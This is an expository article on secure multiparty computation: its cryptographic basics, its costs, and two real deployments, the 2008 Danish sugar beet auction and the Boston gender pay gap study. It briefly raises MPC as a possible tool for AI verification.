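# Secure multiparty computation in practice: where it made blocked data cooperation possible, and whether it could serve AI verification

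## What secure multiparty computation does and what it leaves unprotected

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is a family of cryptographic protocols that let several parties compute an agreed function of their private inputs and learn only the result. For example, three firms can use it to compute the average wage across their payrolls without seeing each other's payrolls. Andrew Yao posed the problem in 1982, and within a few years cryptographers had proved that parties can, in principle, compute any function this way. Making the protocols fast enough for real data took roughly two more decades. The first large practical use came in 2008, when Danish farmers traded sugar beet contracts in an auction that ran on MPC. Government agencies, banks and software companies have since used it too.

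MPC can help when people would gain from combining their data but hold back because they would have to reveal it. It could therefore be useful for AI verification, which means checking whether an AI developer or a state keeps to a rule or agreement about AI. An inspector may want answers from data that the developer will not hand over. Whether MPC suits this task depends on what it protects, whom it protects against, and how much overhead it adds.

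### The ideal trusted party

Cryptographers define the security of MPC by comparing a protocol with an imaginary arrangement in which everyone privately gives their inputs to a trusted party whom nobody can bribe, hack or subpoena. The trusted party computes the agreed function, announces the result and does nothing else. A real protocol, in which the parties only exchange messages among themselves, is secure if it reveals and permits no more than this arrangement would. More exactly, for every attack on the real protocol there must be an attack on the imaginary arrangement with essentially the same effect on what everyone learns and receives. An attacker can influence the trusted party only by choosing what to submit, so attacks on a secure protocol can achieve very little.

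*Secure Multiparty Computation* (Lindell, 2021) explains which guarantees follow from this comparison with a trusted party. One is privacy. Another is correctness, because nobody can make the trusted party miscalculate. Dishonest participants must also choose their inputs independently of everyone else's, which is important in a sealed-bid auction. Some encryption schemes let a bidder turn an encrypted bid of $100 into an encrypted bid of $101 without reading it, so a protocol could keep every bid secret and still let one bidder outbid another by a dollar.

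The definition also means that planners can ask, before considering the cryptography, whether they would be content if an incorruptible accountant did the job. If they would not, MPC will not help them.

### Three salaries and three servers

The simplest way to do without the accountant is secret sharing. It splits a number into random-looking pieces held by different parties, who can recover the number only by combining enough of them. Suppose Anna earns 50 (thousand a year), Ben 62 and Carla 71, and they want to know the total. All arithmetic wraps round at 1,000, as a clock wraps round at 12, so 1,183 counts as 183. Anna picks two random numbers below 1,000, say 417 and 905. She then chooses 728 as the third piece, so that the three add up to her salary (417 + 905 + 728 = 2,050, which counts as 50). She sends one piece to each of three servers, and Ben and Carla do the same with their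 salaries.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum, wrapping at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 417 | 905 | 728 | 50 |
| Ben | 233 | 648 | 181 | 62 |
| Carla | 860 | 94 | 117 | 71 |
| Column total | 510 | 647 | 26 | 183 |

Each server adds up its own column and publishes the result. The three results together give 183, the correct total. An operator who sees only one column can't learn anything about the salaries from it. Even if the operators of servers 1 and 2 pool their data, they learn only the total. Anna's pieces on those servers, 417 and 905, don't reveal her salary, because each possible third piece would give a different salary and all are equally likely.

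Anna, Ben and Carla are the input parties, who supply private data. A computing party runs one of the servers, and a result party receives the output. One organisation can hold several of these roles, but many systems separate them. *ORQ* (Baum and Buxbaum, 2025) describes a database system of the same name in which any number of data owners send pieces to two, three or four servers run by different operators, and only designated analysts receive the answer. The owners and analysts agree beforehand on the query, which is public.

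### Why multiplication and comparison cost more

The salary servers exchanged no messages until the end, because adding the pieces gives the same total as adding the salaries. Multiplication is harder. If x = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and y = y₁ + y₂ + y₃, their product has nine terms, and a term such as x₁y₂ needs one piece from server 1 and another from server 2.

A common remedy is to give every server two of the three pieces, as *Federated Generation of Synthetic RNA-seq Data* (Filienko, De Cock and Pentyala, 2026) sets out step by step. Server 1 holds x₁ and x₂, server 2 holds x₂ and x₃, server 3 holds x₃ and x₁, and likewise for y. Between them they can now compute all nine terms, three each. Each server adds a random mask to its part and sends one number to a neighbour. The three masks sum to zero, and every server again ends up with two pieces of the product. The drawback is that any two servers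 together now hold all three pieces of every value.

An older method, which Donald Beaver published in 1991, works even when each server holds a single piece. Before the inputs arrive, the servers prepare shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c. To multiply x and y they reveal x + a and y + b, which the random numbers mask completely. Each server then computes its share of

(x + a)·y − a·(y + b) + c,

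which simplifies to xy. Each prepared triple works only once, since a second use would leak information.

Comparing two hidden numbers takes a chain of such steps. Baum and Buxbaum gave the example of 7 and 5, which are 0111 and 0101 in binary. The servers find the first position where the two differ, here the third from the left, and take the first number's bit at that position. If it is 1, the first number is larger. Each logical AND or OR takes about as much work as a multiplication, and even this four-bit comparison needs three successive rounds of messages. Harth-Kitzerow and Carle (2022) explained in *High-Throughput Secure Multiparty Computation with an Honest Majority in Various Network Settings* that the number of rounds grows with the longest chain of multiplications that depend on one another, while the amount of traffic grows with the total number of multiplications. Long chains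 therefore run slowly over slow connections. Throughput is high when the servers can run many operations in parallel. On a fast local network, Harth-Kitzerow and Carle reached over 44 billion AND operations a second with three servers.

MPC also adds work unrelated to arithmetic. An ordinary program that filters a table drops the rows that fail, which reveals how many passed. To hide that number, MPC servers must keep every row to the end and mark the rejected ones with a hidden zero. With a naive method, matching two tables of n rows each produces n² rows. Much of the progress in systems such as ORQ comes from avoiding this growth. ORQ sums or counts during the match, so its work grows only slightly faster than the tables.

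### Who might cheat, and what protection costs

Semi-honest security protects against parties that follow the protocol but try to learn from what they see. Malicious security also protects against parties that depart from the protocol. In the salary example, a dishonest operator of server 2 could publish 657 instead of 647, and everyone would accept a total of 193.

Either kind of security fails if too many computing parties collude by pooling their pieces to recover inputs they promised not to see. Many fast protocols assume an honest majority, meaning that more than half of the computing parties do not collude or cheat. Others stay secure when all but one are corrupt, but usually require more traffic. No protocol protects the inputs if all the computing parties collude. The protocol also can't detect operators who privately copy their pieces to one another, because every message in the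 protocol is still correct. Security therefore depends heavily on who runs the servers.

A protocol secure against malicious parties must detect false values without revealing the true ones. *SoK* (De Viti, Anand and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of 25 protocols, describes the usual method for arithmetic. The servers hold shares of a secret key α that none of them knows, and every hidden value x has a tag equal to α·x. A cheater who changes x by δ must change the tag by exactly α·δ. Without knowing α, the cheater has to guess, and the guess succeeds with probability 1/p if the arithmetic is modulo a prime p. When a check fails, the honest parties usually stop. A cheater therefore cannot get a false result accepted but can prevent any result, and may in some cases see the output first. Protocols can guarantee everyone an output only if a majority of the parties are honest.

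Lindell also described a middle setting, covert security, in which a party that cheats may succeed but has a known chance of being caught. It suits parties who have a contract or a reputation to lose.

Recent figures for the overhead of malicious security range from almost nothing to a nearly ninefold increase in traffic. In *Silent Guardians* (2026), a protocol for running a decision tree on private data, the checks add negligible traffic because the demanding step, comparing values, is the same with or without them. In the hard setting where all but one of n parties may cheat, earlier protocols either sent at least 10n numbers per multiplication, against 4n for the semi-honest version, or needed additional encryption machinery. Li and Song (2026), in *Malicious Security Comes Free in SPDZ*, reduced the figure to 4n, but this is a count of messages and assumes an efficient method for preparing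 the random material.

Most measured and estimated overheads are higher. *SLIDE* (2026), on shuffling a hidden list, estimates that the run itself takes 1.5 to 2 times the resources and preparing it takes two to three times. Each server in ORQ sent about three times as much data under its malicious four-server protocol as under its semi-honest three-server one. In *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026), a two-party check of a small network went from 183 to 586 seconds with general-purpose software, and its traffic rose from 1.26 to 10.88 terabytes.

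The spread is due in large part to how well each protocol fits its task. The neural-network check took only 4.3 seconds with a specialised semi-honest protocol, a speedup far larger than the gap between the two security levels. De Viti and colleagues found that a maliciously secure protocol ran faster than a semi-honest one on a slow network, because the semi-honest one sent much more data. For a specialised protocol with an honest majority, it seems reasonable to expect overhead of a factor of two or three from malicious security. With general-purpose software, traffic can grow far more.

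In absolute terms, the running times are tolerable for statistics but poor for anything interactive. ORQ with malicious security took 42 minutes to run the slowest query in a standard database benchmark on about a gigabyte of data over a local network. With ten times the data and a slower network, it took 18 hours.

Malicious security is also hard to get right. Brüggemann and Schneider broke four published protocols by exploiting the checks meant to catch cheaters (*When Trying to Catch Cheaters Breaks the MPC*, 2026). As a result, Baum had to repair ORQ, which added modest overhead (*To Catch a Cheater*, 2026).

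### Two problems the trusted party would have too

Suppose Ben enters 162 instead of 62. The trusted party cannot detect this and announces 283. The same happens under MPC, even with malicious security, because its checks only force the servers to compute correctly on whatever Ben entered. Ben can subtract the extra 100 to get the true total, while Anna and Carla are left with a false one.

An input is valid if it has the permitted form or range, and true if it matches the facts. Cryptography can check validity. The servers can compare each hidden salary with an upper and a lower limit, or Ben can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. With limits of 20 and 300, either method would reject an entry of 900 but accept 162, whether or not it was true.

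The parties need something from outside the protocol to ensure that the inputs are true. Lindell suggested that the payroll office sign Ben's salary and the servers verify the signature as part of the computation, which can add significant overhead. The parties then have to rely on the payroll office to be honest. That may be a real improvement if the office has no stake in the result, but it doesn't help if Ben runs the office.

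The other problem is that the result itself can reveal a person's input. If only Anna and Ben took part, each could work out the other's salary from the total. No protocol could prevent this, because the trusted party would have announced the same number. In *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022) calculated how quickly this risk falls as the group grows. They measured a person's privacy as entropy, the attacker's remaining uncertainty about the salary in bits, and calculated how much of it a published average removes. The attacker's own salary did not affect the result, since the attacker can subtract it. Protection comes from the other participants who are not working with the attacker. With at least five of them, the average removed less than 5% of the entropy for a realistic spread of salaries; reducing the loss to 1% took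 24.

Repeating a computation weakens the protection. If Carla leaves and the others run it again, subtracting the new total of 112 from the old total of 183 gives her salary exactly. Repetition reveals less in larger groups. Baccarini and colleagues found that when half of the participants changed between two runs, the second run revealed about 30% as much information about a person who stayed as the first had.

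If a result would reveal too much, the servers can add random noise before anyone sees it. Differential privacy is the standard way to decide how much noise to add. It requires that, for any two datasets that differ in one person's record, the probability of any given result differs by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε protects people better but makes the result less accurate. Filienko and colleagues combined the two techniques in a system that hospitals could use to jointly produce artificial patient data. MPC hides the inputs, and differential privacy limits what the output reveals.

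### Related techniques

Private set intersection (PSI) is a special case of MPC that finds the entries two lists share, or a statistic about them, without revealing the rest. Because it does only this, it can be very fast. Lindell wrote that the best protocols process millions of entries in a few seconds. Homomorphic encryption lets a single server, rather than a group of independent ones, compute on encrypted data that it cannot decrypt. But Baum and Buxbaum judged the fully general kind orders of magnitude slower than the alternatives.

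A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that keeps data from the machine's operator and can report which code it runs. Baum and Buxbaum rated enclaves the cheapest of these options to run but also the riskiest, because users have to trust the chip and its maker. With MPC, users have to trust that several operators will not collude. Zero-knowledge proofs let one party convince others of a fact about its own data, and protocol designers often build them into MPC to keep participants honest.

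### When cooperation was really blocked

A group can use MPC without needing it. The deployments are worth studying for what they changed, and judging that requires some facts that cryptography papers often omit.

How much MPC helps depends partly on what had stopped the cooperation. A statute or a duty of confidence may have forbidden the transfer of records, or competitors may have feared what the others would do with the numbers. An organisation may also have refused to hold the pooled data because it would be liable for a breach, even if everyone trusted it to hold the data. Fees and months of negotiation can be obstacles too. MPC can help rivals directly, since they no longer have to show one another their numbers. It overcomes a legal obstacle only if a regulator or court accepts that sending out random-looking pieces is different from disclosing the records. It may add to the expense,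 because someone has to pay for the servers and the specialists.

What the parties would realistically have done without secure computation matters just as much. Sometimes an accountant or a statistics office would have acted as the trusted party. In other cases, the parties might have used a contract, an enclave or coarser figures, or had no project at all. In genomic research, the barrier to using data is easy to overstate. Filienko and colleagues described researchers who negotiate complex contracts, complete long training courses or work inside controlled facilities to use patient data. This access is slow and burdensome, but it exists, so a system that replaced it would mainly save effort rather than allow research that was previously impossible.

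Whether the cooperation lasted also matters. A single run on a research grant shows that the protocol can handle real data, but it is much weaker evidence that the participants valued the answer enough to pay for it themselves. Regular use after the cryptographers have left is better evidence of that. Some questions need an answer only once, though, so a project that stopped after answering one of them has not failed.

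## The Danish sugar beet auction of 2008

Danish farmers grow sugar beet under contracts that entitle and oblige them to deliver a fixed quantity to the country's only sugar producer, which in 2008 was Danisco. In January of that year, 1,229 bidders took part in a sealed-bid auction that moved these contracts between farms and used MPC in place of an auctioneer. Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues designed the auction and described it in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*. Nearly all the evidence about how it went comes from them or their associates.

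### Why the contracts had to move

The first obstacle to trade was a contract rather than secrecy. The right to deliver beet went with the land, and an agreement between Danisco and the growers' association, Danske Sukkerroedyrkere (DKS), banned growers from selling it separately. A grower who broke the ban lost the right. *Danisco A/S mod Konkurrencerådet* (2005), a ruling by Denmark's competition appeals tribunal (Konkurrenceankenævnet), gives the text of the ban and the exceptions that Danisco and DKS had tried. In 1996 they let growers east of the Great Belt, the strait that divides the country, sell to growers west of it at fixed prices. Danisco subsidised the transfer, so sellers received 2,800 kroner a ton while buyers paid 1,800. The aim was to transfer about 30,000 tons, but growers traded only about half of that.

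The Competition Council ordered an end to a similar scheme in 2003, after growers on the islands of Zealand and Møn complained that they could buy only once growers elsewhere had filled their quotas, according to the Danish Competition Authority's *Structural agreement concerning sugar beets* (2003). The tribunal later annulled the order and sent the case back. Meanwhile, Danisco and DKS allowed growers to lease rights to one another for 2004 and 2005, according to the Authority's *Danisco and Danish Sugar-Beet Growers agreed upon a new agreement* (2004). Their agreement for 2006 to 2010 allowed freer trade.

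By then growers badly needed a way to trade contracts. *SIMAP Kontraktbørs*, by Bogetoft, Damgaard and colleagues, explained to Danish farmers that the EU was cutting the price of white sugar by 36% and that of beet by about 40% between 2006 and 2009. Danisco closed one of its three factories, which left many growers far from the nearest remaining one. Several of the auction's designers had already studied the possible gains from trade. *Reallocating sugar beet contracts* (2007), by Bogetoft, Boye and colleagues, used a model of Danish beet production to examine whether the industry could survive if less efficient farmers transferred production to more efficient ones. It estimated that an efficient reallocation could have more than doubled the growers' combined profit even at the old prices, without any grower becoming more efficient.

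Growers who wanted to trade still had to find each other through paper advertisements and personal connections, according to Pagter in *Using Market Design and Cryptography to Enable New Business*. None of the roughly 3,000 potential buyers and sellers could look up a going price. The designers proposed a double auction, in which buyers and sellers submit sealed bids and all trades happen at a single price.

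### A double auction with five growers

Suppose five growers take part, and the price per ton can be any multiple of 100 kroner from 100 to 800. Hansen would buy 300 tons at 400 kroner or less, but only 100 tons at a higher price, up to 700. Jensen would buy 200 tons at up to 500. Møller offers a contract for 150 tons at 200 or more, Olsen offers one for 150 tons at 400 or more, and Lund offers one for 200 tons at 600 or more. The auctioneer adds up the tons wanted and the tons offered at each price.

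| Price (kroner per ton) | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tons wanted | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 300 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Tons offered | 0 | 150 | 150 | 300 | 300 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The two totals meet at 500 kroner, which is the clearing price. Hansen buys 100 tons and Jensen buys 200. Møller and Olsen sell, and Lund keeps his contract.

A bidder gains little by misstating his value, because his bid mostly decides whether he trades and seldom affects the price. Møller would have accepted 200 kroner a ton and receives 500. He would have received the same if he had asked for 500, but if he had asked for 700, he would have sold nothing and missed a gain of 300 kroner a ton. Lund, who values his contract at 600 a ton, could have ensured a sale by asking for 400, but the clearing price would then have fallen to 400 and he would have lost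 200 kroner a ton.

*SIMAP Kontraktbørs* goes further and tells farmers that even in a small auction a bidder can't move the price to his own advantage, which is too strong. Jensen's bid helps to set the price here, and if he claimed he would pay at most 400, the price might fall to 400, depending on the rule for when supply and demand don't match. But with more than a thousand bidders, each has little chance of being in Jensen's position. Pagter more carefully attributed the advantage of honest bidding to both the auction's design and the size of the market.

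Honest bids also create the confidentiality problem. If farmers bid what a contract is worth to them, the bids accurately show how much each farm can earn from beet.

### Finding an acceptable auctioneer

Such a record would have helped Danisco when it renegotiated the growers' contracts, which it did regularly and which included the formula for what it paid them. As a monopoly buyer, it could have used knowledge of how much each grower could earn to judge how hard to bargain. Bogetoft and colleagues pointed out that even if Danisco never misused the bids, farmers might bid differently for fear that it would, and so spoil the result.

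Yet Danisco would not accept an auction that excluded it. The company administered the quantities in each contract, and some contracts secured farmers' debts to the company. DKS therefore could not run the auction alone either, according to ERCIM News, a European computing research magazine. A consultancy could have acted as the trusted auctioneer, but the designers reported that this would have been very expensive.

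They therefore divided the auctioneer's role among Danisco, DKS and their own research project, SIMAP, which the Danish Strategic Research Council funded. Each of the three would run one server, and no server would hold a readable bid.

### From the farmer's browser to the clearing price

Bidding ran from 17 December 2007 to 7 January 2008. A buyer could enter up to five combinations of price and quantity, and a seller named one minimum price for each contract. A small program in the farmer's browser turned the bid into a list of quantities, one for each of 4,000 possible prices. It split the quantities by secret sharing and encrypted the pieces before they left the farmer's computer. A database stored the encrypted pieces until the deadline.

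To avoid encrypting three separate pieces of every quantity, which would have tripled the amount of data, the program chose three short keys. Each key could generate a long series of random-looking numbers, and the program added one number from each series to every quantity. It encrypted the keys so that each server could open only two of the three, and sent them with the list of masked quantities. With two keys, a server couldn't remove the mask, but it could calculate its own piece of each quantity.

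But any two servers together held all three keys and could have read every bid. Danisco and DKS were unlikely to collude because they had opposing interests, but farmers also had to trust SIMAP not to collude with either. Bogetoft suggested a stronger guarantee in Copenhagen Business School's *First-ever large-scale economic application of multi-party computation* (2008), saying that each party needs to trust only some of the participants, possibly only itself. Some MPC protocols do allow a party to trust only itself, but the one used in the auction did not.

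On 14 January, a representative of each computing party plugged in a USB stick with that party's secret keys and typed a password. The servers were three ordinary Dell laptops on a local network. Each laptop first added up its pieces of the bids to get hidden totals of demand and supply at every price.

The servers then found the clearing price by binary search. In the five-grower example, they would start near the middle, at 400 kroner, and find that demand exceeds supply, so the price must be higher. At 600, supply exceeds demand, so the price must be lower, and at 500 the two match. Each comparison halves the remaining range, so 4,000 prices needed only about 12 comparisons. The servers could safely publish each result because anyone who later learned the clearing price could work it out, since demand exceeds supply below that price and supply exceeds demand above it.

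To compare two hidden totals, the servers needed to find only a single digit. In a decimal version, they would add 1,000 to the demand and subtract the supply. At 400 kroner this gives 1,000 + 500 − 300 = 1,200, and the 1 in the thousands place means that demand is at least as large as supply. At 600 kroner it gives 1,000 + 100 − 500 = 600, which has no thousands digit. The real system did this in binary, with 2³² in place of 1,000. To keep the rest of the number hidden, the servers subtracted a large random number, itself hidden from all of them, and published the result. They then added the random number back in hidden form, bit by bit, tracking the carries up to the digit they needed. The designers' method took fewer than 20 rounds of messages per comparison, compared with more than 100 for an earlier method.

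At the end, the servers revealed the clearing price and how much each bidder would buy or sell. If supply and demand did not match exactly, they also opened a few bids near the margin when these were needed to settle the price. Everything else stayed hidden, so in the example, Danisco would never learn that Hansen wanted another 200 tons at 400 kroner, or that Lund would have sold at 600.

Bids submitted on paper did not have this protection until they were typed in. Danisco Sugar's notice to growers, *Kontraktbørs for sukkerroekontrakter* (2007), included paper forms for those who had not registered for the company's online service, with a request to return them early to leave time for typing. Whoever typed in these bids must have seen them, so the designers' statement that no single party had access to the bids at any time can't have been true of the paper ones. This affected a minority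 of growers, since most bid from their home computers, according to *SIMAP Kontraktbørs*.

### Choosing not to know

The designers settled for semi-honest security because none of the three computing parties seriously suspected another of deviating from the protocol. A dishonest party could have altered its pieces to shift the price, and the protocol had no checks meant to catch this.

The computing parties worried about holding the data. An organisation that stores a thousand farmers' confidential bids needs rules on who may see them and has to answer for any leak. Bogetoft and colleagues wrote that with semi-honest security one can "choose not to know" the sensitive data and so avoid sole responsibility for keeping it secret. This benefit is separate from protection against a snooping rival, because even an organisation that everyone trusts may prefer not to hold data it could lose.

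The designers also left out protection against cheating bidders, although they had worked out how to provide it. A dishonest bidder could submit numbers far larger than the system expected and perhaps make the computation fail. Preventing this would have required the servers to check the form of every bid and do their arithmetic with numbers about twice as long. The designers judged the risk too small to justify the extra computation. An attacker would have had to write a substitute for the browser program and pass it off as the original, and bidders wanted the auction to work. A buyer also could not profit from an inconsistent bid, such as one that asked for more tons as the price rose.

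False bids were hardly a problem because bids committed farmers to trade at the stated price, even though nobody could look up what a contract was worth to each of them. DKS invoiced the buyers and paid the sellers. The only fact that needed checking was whether a seller held the contract on offer, and Danisco already had a register of contracts. Its website and the paper forms showed each seller the quantities available for sale.

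### What the auction achieved

The auction transferred about 25,000 tons of production rights. A widely used survey chapter, Talviste (2015), in *Practical Applications of Secure Multiparty Computation*, misprints this as 25 tonnes, which would be less than a single contract in the example above. Denmark's quota had been about 421,000 tons of sugar a few years earlier, and the country had since sold 13.5% of it back to the EU, so the auction probably transferred around 7% of what remained. The 1996 scheme had transferred about 15,000 tons with the help of a subsidy, though under very different market conditions.

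The computation took about thirty minutes, according to ERCIM News. The designers did not formally time the real run, because they felt they should compute only what they had told the participants they would. In trials with random bids on the same equipment, the servers spent most of their time decrypting pieces when there were 500 or more bidders. The real auction involved about nine million separate numbers, so decryption took longer than the search for the price, which had required the new cryptography.

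The designers surveyed farmers who had just submitted their bids. Of those who answered, 78% agreed or strongly agreed that it was important to keep their bids confidential, 18% did not know and 3% disagreed. In addition, 86% were satisfied with the confidentiality on offer and 81% thought that the exchange made trading easy. Confidentiality therefore mattered to the farmers who took part, but the survey does not show whether they would have stayed away from an ordinary auction. It also left out anyone who distrusted the exchange too much to bid. Bogetoft and colleagues acknowledged that most farmers would have had no idea what MPC was, so their answers could not count as support for that technique. *World's first commercial use of multi-party computation*, from Partisia, a company that one of the designers co-founded, reports that 81% found that MPC simplified trading, although the question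 was about the exchange.

### Did the market need cryptography?

*Efficient and Confidential Reallocation of Contracts* (2012), a later account of the auction, describes conflicting interests and scattered knowledge as the primary obstacle to economic gains in many settings. The Danish case supports this only in part. Danisco and DKS had relaxed their ban on trade before the auction, without any cryptography, and growers could still trade privately while the exchange was open. Growers lacked a central market, but any exchange that both sides accepted could have provided one. Denmark already had an exchange for milk quotas, which Danisco cited as the model for the new one.

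The designers conceded that the chance to have a cheap electronic exchange, "secure or not", was certainly a major reason why Danisco and DKS took part. But they believed that security also played a role, and the decision makers at both organisations recognised the confidentiality problem when interviewed.

The designers' better argument is that MPC removed the need to negotiate a security policy. To run a conventional auction, Danisco and DKS would have had to agree on who could see the bids and when, and on who would be liable for a leak. The designers thought these talks could have taken very long and perhaps stopped the project. Hiring a consultancy would not have solved the problem, because both sides would still have had to approve its security policy. The decision makers said that having no such policy to negotiate made the arrangements easy to explain to farmers. The argument is plausible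 because the two organisations had opposing interests, but it rests on the designers' guess about talks that never took place.

The cost comparison is weaker still. A consultancy looked expensive next to a research team that worked for free, as the designers themselves pointed out. They accepted that the experiment had not produced a business plan, but argued that someone has to develop an MPC system only once and can then spread the cost over many auctions, including repeats of the same one. A later Danish service, Energiauktion.dk, gives this argument some support. Talviste described how it bought electricity for small and medium-sized companies through a similar auction. However, its computing parties all ran in Amazon's cloud, so they were less separate than the three organisations in the beet auction.

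### Why not a simpler design?

The designers considered a simpler scheme that is common in electronic voting. Farmers would encrypt their bids for one party but send them to another, which would shuffle them before passing them on. The first party would then decrypt the bids without knowing who had made them, but it would still learn how much growers wanted to buy or sell at every price, not just the price at which they traded. Danisco could in principle have used this information to decide, for example, what to charge for expanding its factories' capacity. The designers were unsure how much this mattered in practice, and they chose full MPC partly to avoid having to settle the question.

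They also rejected a tamper-proof hardware box that would receive all the bids, compute the price and output nothing else. Even if nobody could break into it, they argued, someone would have to install it, update it and back it up. Danisco and DKS would then have the same argument as with an ordinary server, over who should administer a machine that held every bid in readable form. The box would also give outside attackers a single target. The designers thought secure hardware would be more useful if each computing party used it to protect its own server.

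Modern secure enclaves weaken this argument somewhat. An enclave can report which code it runs, so its administrator can't secretly replace the program, but the parties would still have to agree on who maintains it and which updates to accept. MPC also required Danisco, DKS and the farmers to rely on the people who wrote the code, even though none of them had to hand over the bids. All three laptops ran software from the SIMAP team, and farmers bid through a program from SIMAP's web server.

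### How long the auctions lasted

Bogetoft and colleagues reported a second successful run of the exchange in the later version of their paper, and Talviste, relying on a 2011 talk by another of the designers, wrote that growers used it again in subsequent years. Only Partisia gives an end date, saying the auction ran every year until 2015, "when it was no longer needed". If so, Danisco's sugar business, which became Nordic Sugar after a change of owner, kept using the exchange for years after the original experiment. That is better evidence of the exchange's value than the first run, although it comes from a company that sells the technology.

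Partisia did not explain why the need ended. Private sales had continued alongside the exchange. Nordic Sugar told growers in *Roekontrakten for 2011* (2010) that any contract holder could still sell to another party. The most likely cause is the end of the quotas. The EU abolished them on 30 September 2017, as FDBusiness' *The End of EU Sugar Production Quotas* reports, so a right bought in early 2015 would have had only about two harvests left under the old system. None of the designers' accounts confirms this connection.

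## The Boston study of pay gaps between women and men

The Boston study of pay gaps has run for longer than the Danish auction and uses much simpler cryptography, because the servers only have to compute sums. Since 2015, employers in and around the city have used MPC to add up what they pay women and men, so that researchers can compare average pay without seeing any one employer's figures. Finding someone willing to run the study was harder than the cryptography, and the totals are still hard to interpret.

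### A pledge that nobody could carry out

In 2013 Boston's mayor set out to make the city the best in the US for working women. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the mayor's office and local businesses, asked employers to sign a compact, and over 200 eventually did. Signers promised to look for pay gaps in their own organisations and to give pay data to a third party, which would publish a report without identifying the employers.

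At first, no third party would take the data. The Boston University team that later built the system explained in the Future of Privacy Forum's *DE-ID 201 Webinar Meeting Notes* (2018) that the third party's lawyers did not want to be liable for storing it, because some 200 companies and their employees could have sued after a breach. Removing the companies' names would not have helped much, since anyone could recognise a listed company from its headcount and wage bill. *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024), a case study based on interviews at the university and the Council, found that businesses supported the project but feared the legal and commercial risks of sharing payroll data. The Council's director at the time said the Council had spent more than a year consulting experts without finding a method that would protect employers' confidentiality.

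This is better evidence of a real obstacle than the Danish designers had. They could only guess how talks over a security policy would have gone, whereas the Council had employers' promises and still could not collect the data. But the obstacle applied only to voluntary reporting. Himmelsbach and colleagues pointed out that UK law requires employers with more than 250 staff to report their gender pay gaps.

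### Two employers and two sums

The university team first tried existing software, as Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues (2016) recounted in *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application*. One open-source system needed two servers that stayed online throughout, and the Council did not have the expertise to run one. If the university had run the Council's server too, employers would have had to trust the university with both servers. A commercial alternative used servers outside the US, so American employers could not be sure what recourse they would have if the operators colluded. The team therefore designed a protocol that everyone except the university could use with only a web browser.

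Suppose a bank pays the women in one job category a total of $320,000 a year, and a hospital pays the women in the same category $450,000. In thousands, these totals are 320 and 450, and arithmetic again wraps round at 1,000. The Council first creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages, and a private key, which only the Council can use to decrypt them. It puts the public key on the university's server.

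The bank's browser picks a random number, 871, as a mask and adds it to the true total. The sum is 1,191, which counts as 191. The browser sends this masked total to the university's server, along with the mask, which it first encrypts with the Council's public key so that the university can store it but not read it. The hospital's browser does the same with a mask of 264.

| | True total | Mask (only the Council can read it) | Masked total (on the university's server) |
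|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 320 | 871 | 191 |
| Hospital | 450 | 264 | 714 |
| Sum, wrapping at 1,000 | 770 | 135 | 905 |

When the session closes, the server adds the masked totals and gets 905. The Council downloads this sum and the encrypted masks, decrypts the masks and adds them to get 135. It then subtracts 135 from 905 to get 770, the true total for both employers. The university sees only random-looking numbers and does not learn the result unless the Council shares it. The Council sees the result and the masks, which on their own reveal nothing about either employer.

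The real software does this for every cell of a table at once. Its arithmetic can wrap around at 2⁶⁴, which is far larger than any wage bill. Dividing total pay by the number of employees then gives the averages.

Small groups of employers offer little protection, so the server does not release a sum until at least five employers have submitted data. For figures on a single industry, the Council required at least eight employers until 2023 and five in 2025. These minimums are a crude safeguard because a total reveals more about an employer that accounts for most of it. In 2023, eight healthcare employers supplied half of the study's records.

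### What collusion would expose

If the university and the Council pooled their data, they could recover every figure the employers submitted. For the bank, they would subtract 871 from 191 and get −680, which wraps round to 320. They would not see a list of salaries, because employers submit only totals. But if a company had just one woman among its executives, the total for women executives would be her salary.

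A dishonest university could read employers' data without the Council's help. Employers' browsers fetch the Council's public key from the university's server, so the university could substitute its own key, read the masks, and encrypt them again for the Council. The result would still be correct and nobody would notice the attack, which semi-honest security does not cover.

Lapets and colleagues accepted these risks because of the two organisations' incentives. The Council wanted the study to succeed, and the university's institute depended on its reputation for integrity. Neither had an obvious use for one employer's wage bill, and holding it would have exposed them to the liability that had deterred others. The designers wrote that their approach "leverages the incentives provided by existing privacy law rather than trying to supplant it". They also wanted to admit any number of employers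 without linking the data to them. They thought protection against malicious parties would conflict with this, because it would require them to know the participants in advance or identify who had sent each input. A simple protocol was also easier to explain, which Himmelsbach and colleagues considered a major reason why business leaders trusted it.

This reasoning is sound for two organisations with little to gain from cheating, but it is weaker when the threat comes from outsiders. A court could order both to hand over what they hold, and employers were already worried about lawsuits. The best protection against such an order is for the Council to destroy its private key after each session, but the designers left that to the Council. The 2016 version also used 1,024-bit RSA encryption, which US federal standards had already ruled out for government use. Since the masked totals and the encrypted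 masks were on the same server, a thief who copied its database and broke that encryption could have read everything.

Even with the cryptography, some employers insisted that the university and the Council sign non-disclosure agreements, although the data each received was meaningless on its own. The designers thought a "non-collusion agreement" with civil penalties would have protected employers better.

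### Ten years of reports

The first session, in 2015, involved about 40 employers. The City of Boston's *First-of-its-kind report on Greater Boston gender wage gap released* gave the results of the second session, in 2016. The table combines these results with figures from the Boston Women's Workforce Council (2018), its *2019 Report Highlights* (2019), *BWWC 2021 Annual Report Data* (2021) and *2023 Annual Report* (2023), and Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026).

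| Year | Employers | Employees | Women's shortfall per dollar earned by men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 69 | 112,629 | 23 cents |
| 2017 | 114 | 166,705 | 24 cents |
| 2019 | 123 | 136,437 | 30 cents |
| 2021 | 134 | 155,925 | 30 cents |
| 2023 | 103 | 165,475 | 21 cents |
| 2025 | 101 | about 125,000 | 12 cents |

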